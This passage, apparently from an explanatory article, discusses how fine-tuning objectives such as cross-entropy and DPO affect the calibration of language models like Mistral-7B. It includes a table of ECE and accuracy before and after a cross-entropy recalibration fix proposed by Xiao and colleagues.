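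*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effect of the training objective from that of fine-tuning itself. The version fine-tuned with both cross-entropy and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version fine-tuned with cross-entropy alone were better calibrated. The DPO version also had more training, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it shows that fine-tuning does not always ruin calibration.

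Xiao and colleagues propose a fix that provides further evidence. They fine-tuned four models that had gone through RLHF or DPO, using cross-entropy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions for five passes at a low learning rate. The table gives the results on 2,000 other questions from the same sources.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
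| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Five passes over a small dataset improved calibration considerably. The models initially made many confident mistakes on the training questions, and cross-entropy penalises such mistakes heavily. Whether repeated passes harm calibration therefore depends on how confident the model is at the start and how closely it ends up fitting its training set.

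Stronger fine-tuning, which also trained the Llama model on the text of the questions, raised its accuracy to 83.4%. Its ECE was 0.090, despite an added penalty on calibration error. ECE, at least, can be zero at any accuracy, since giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy would achieve this without changing any answer. Xiao and colleagues argue that perfect calibration becomes impossible above a certain accuracy, but they define that level as the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach.
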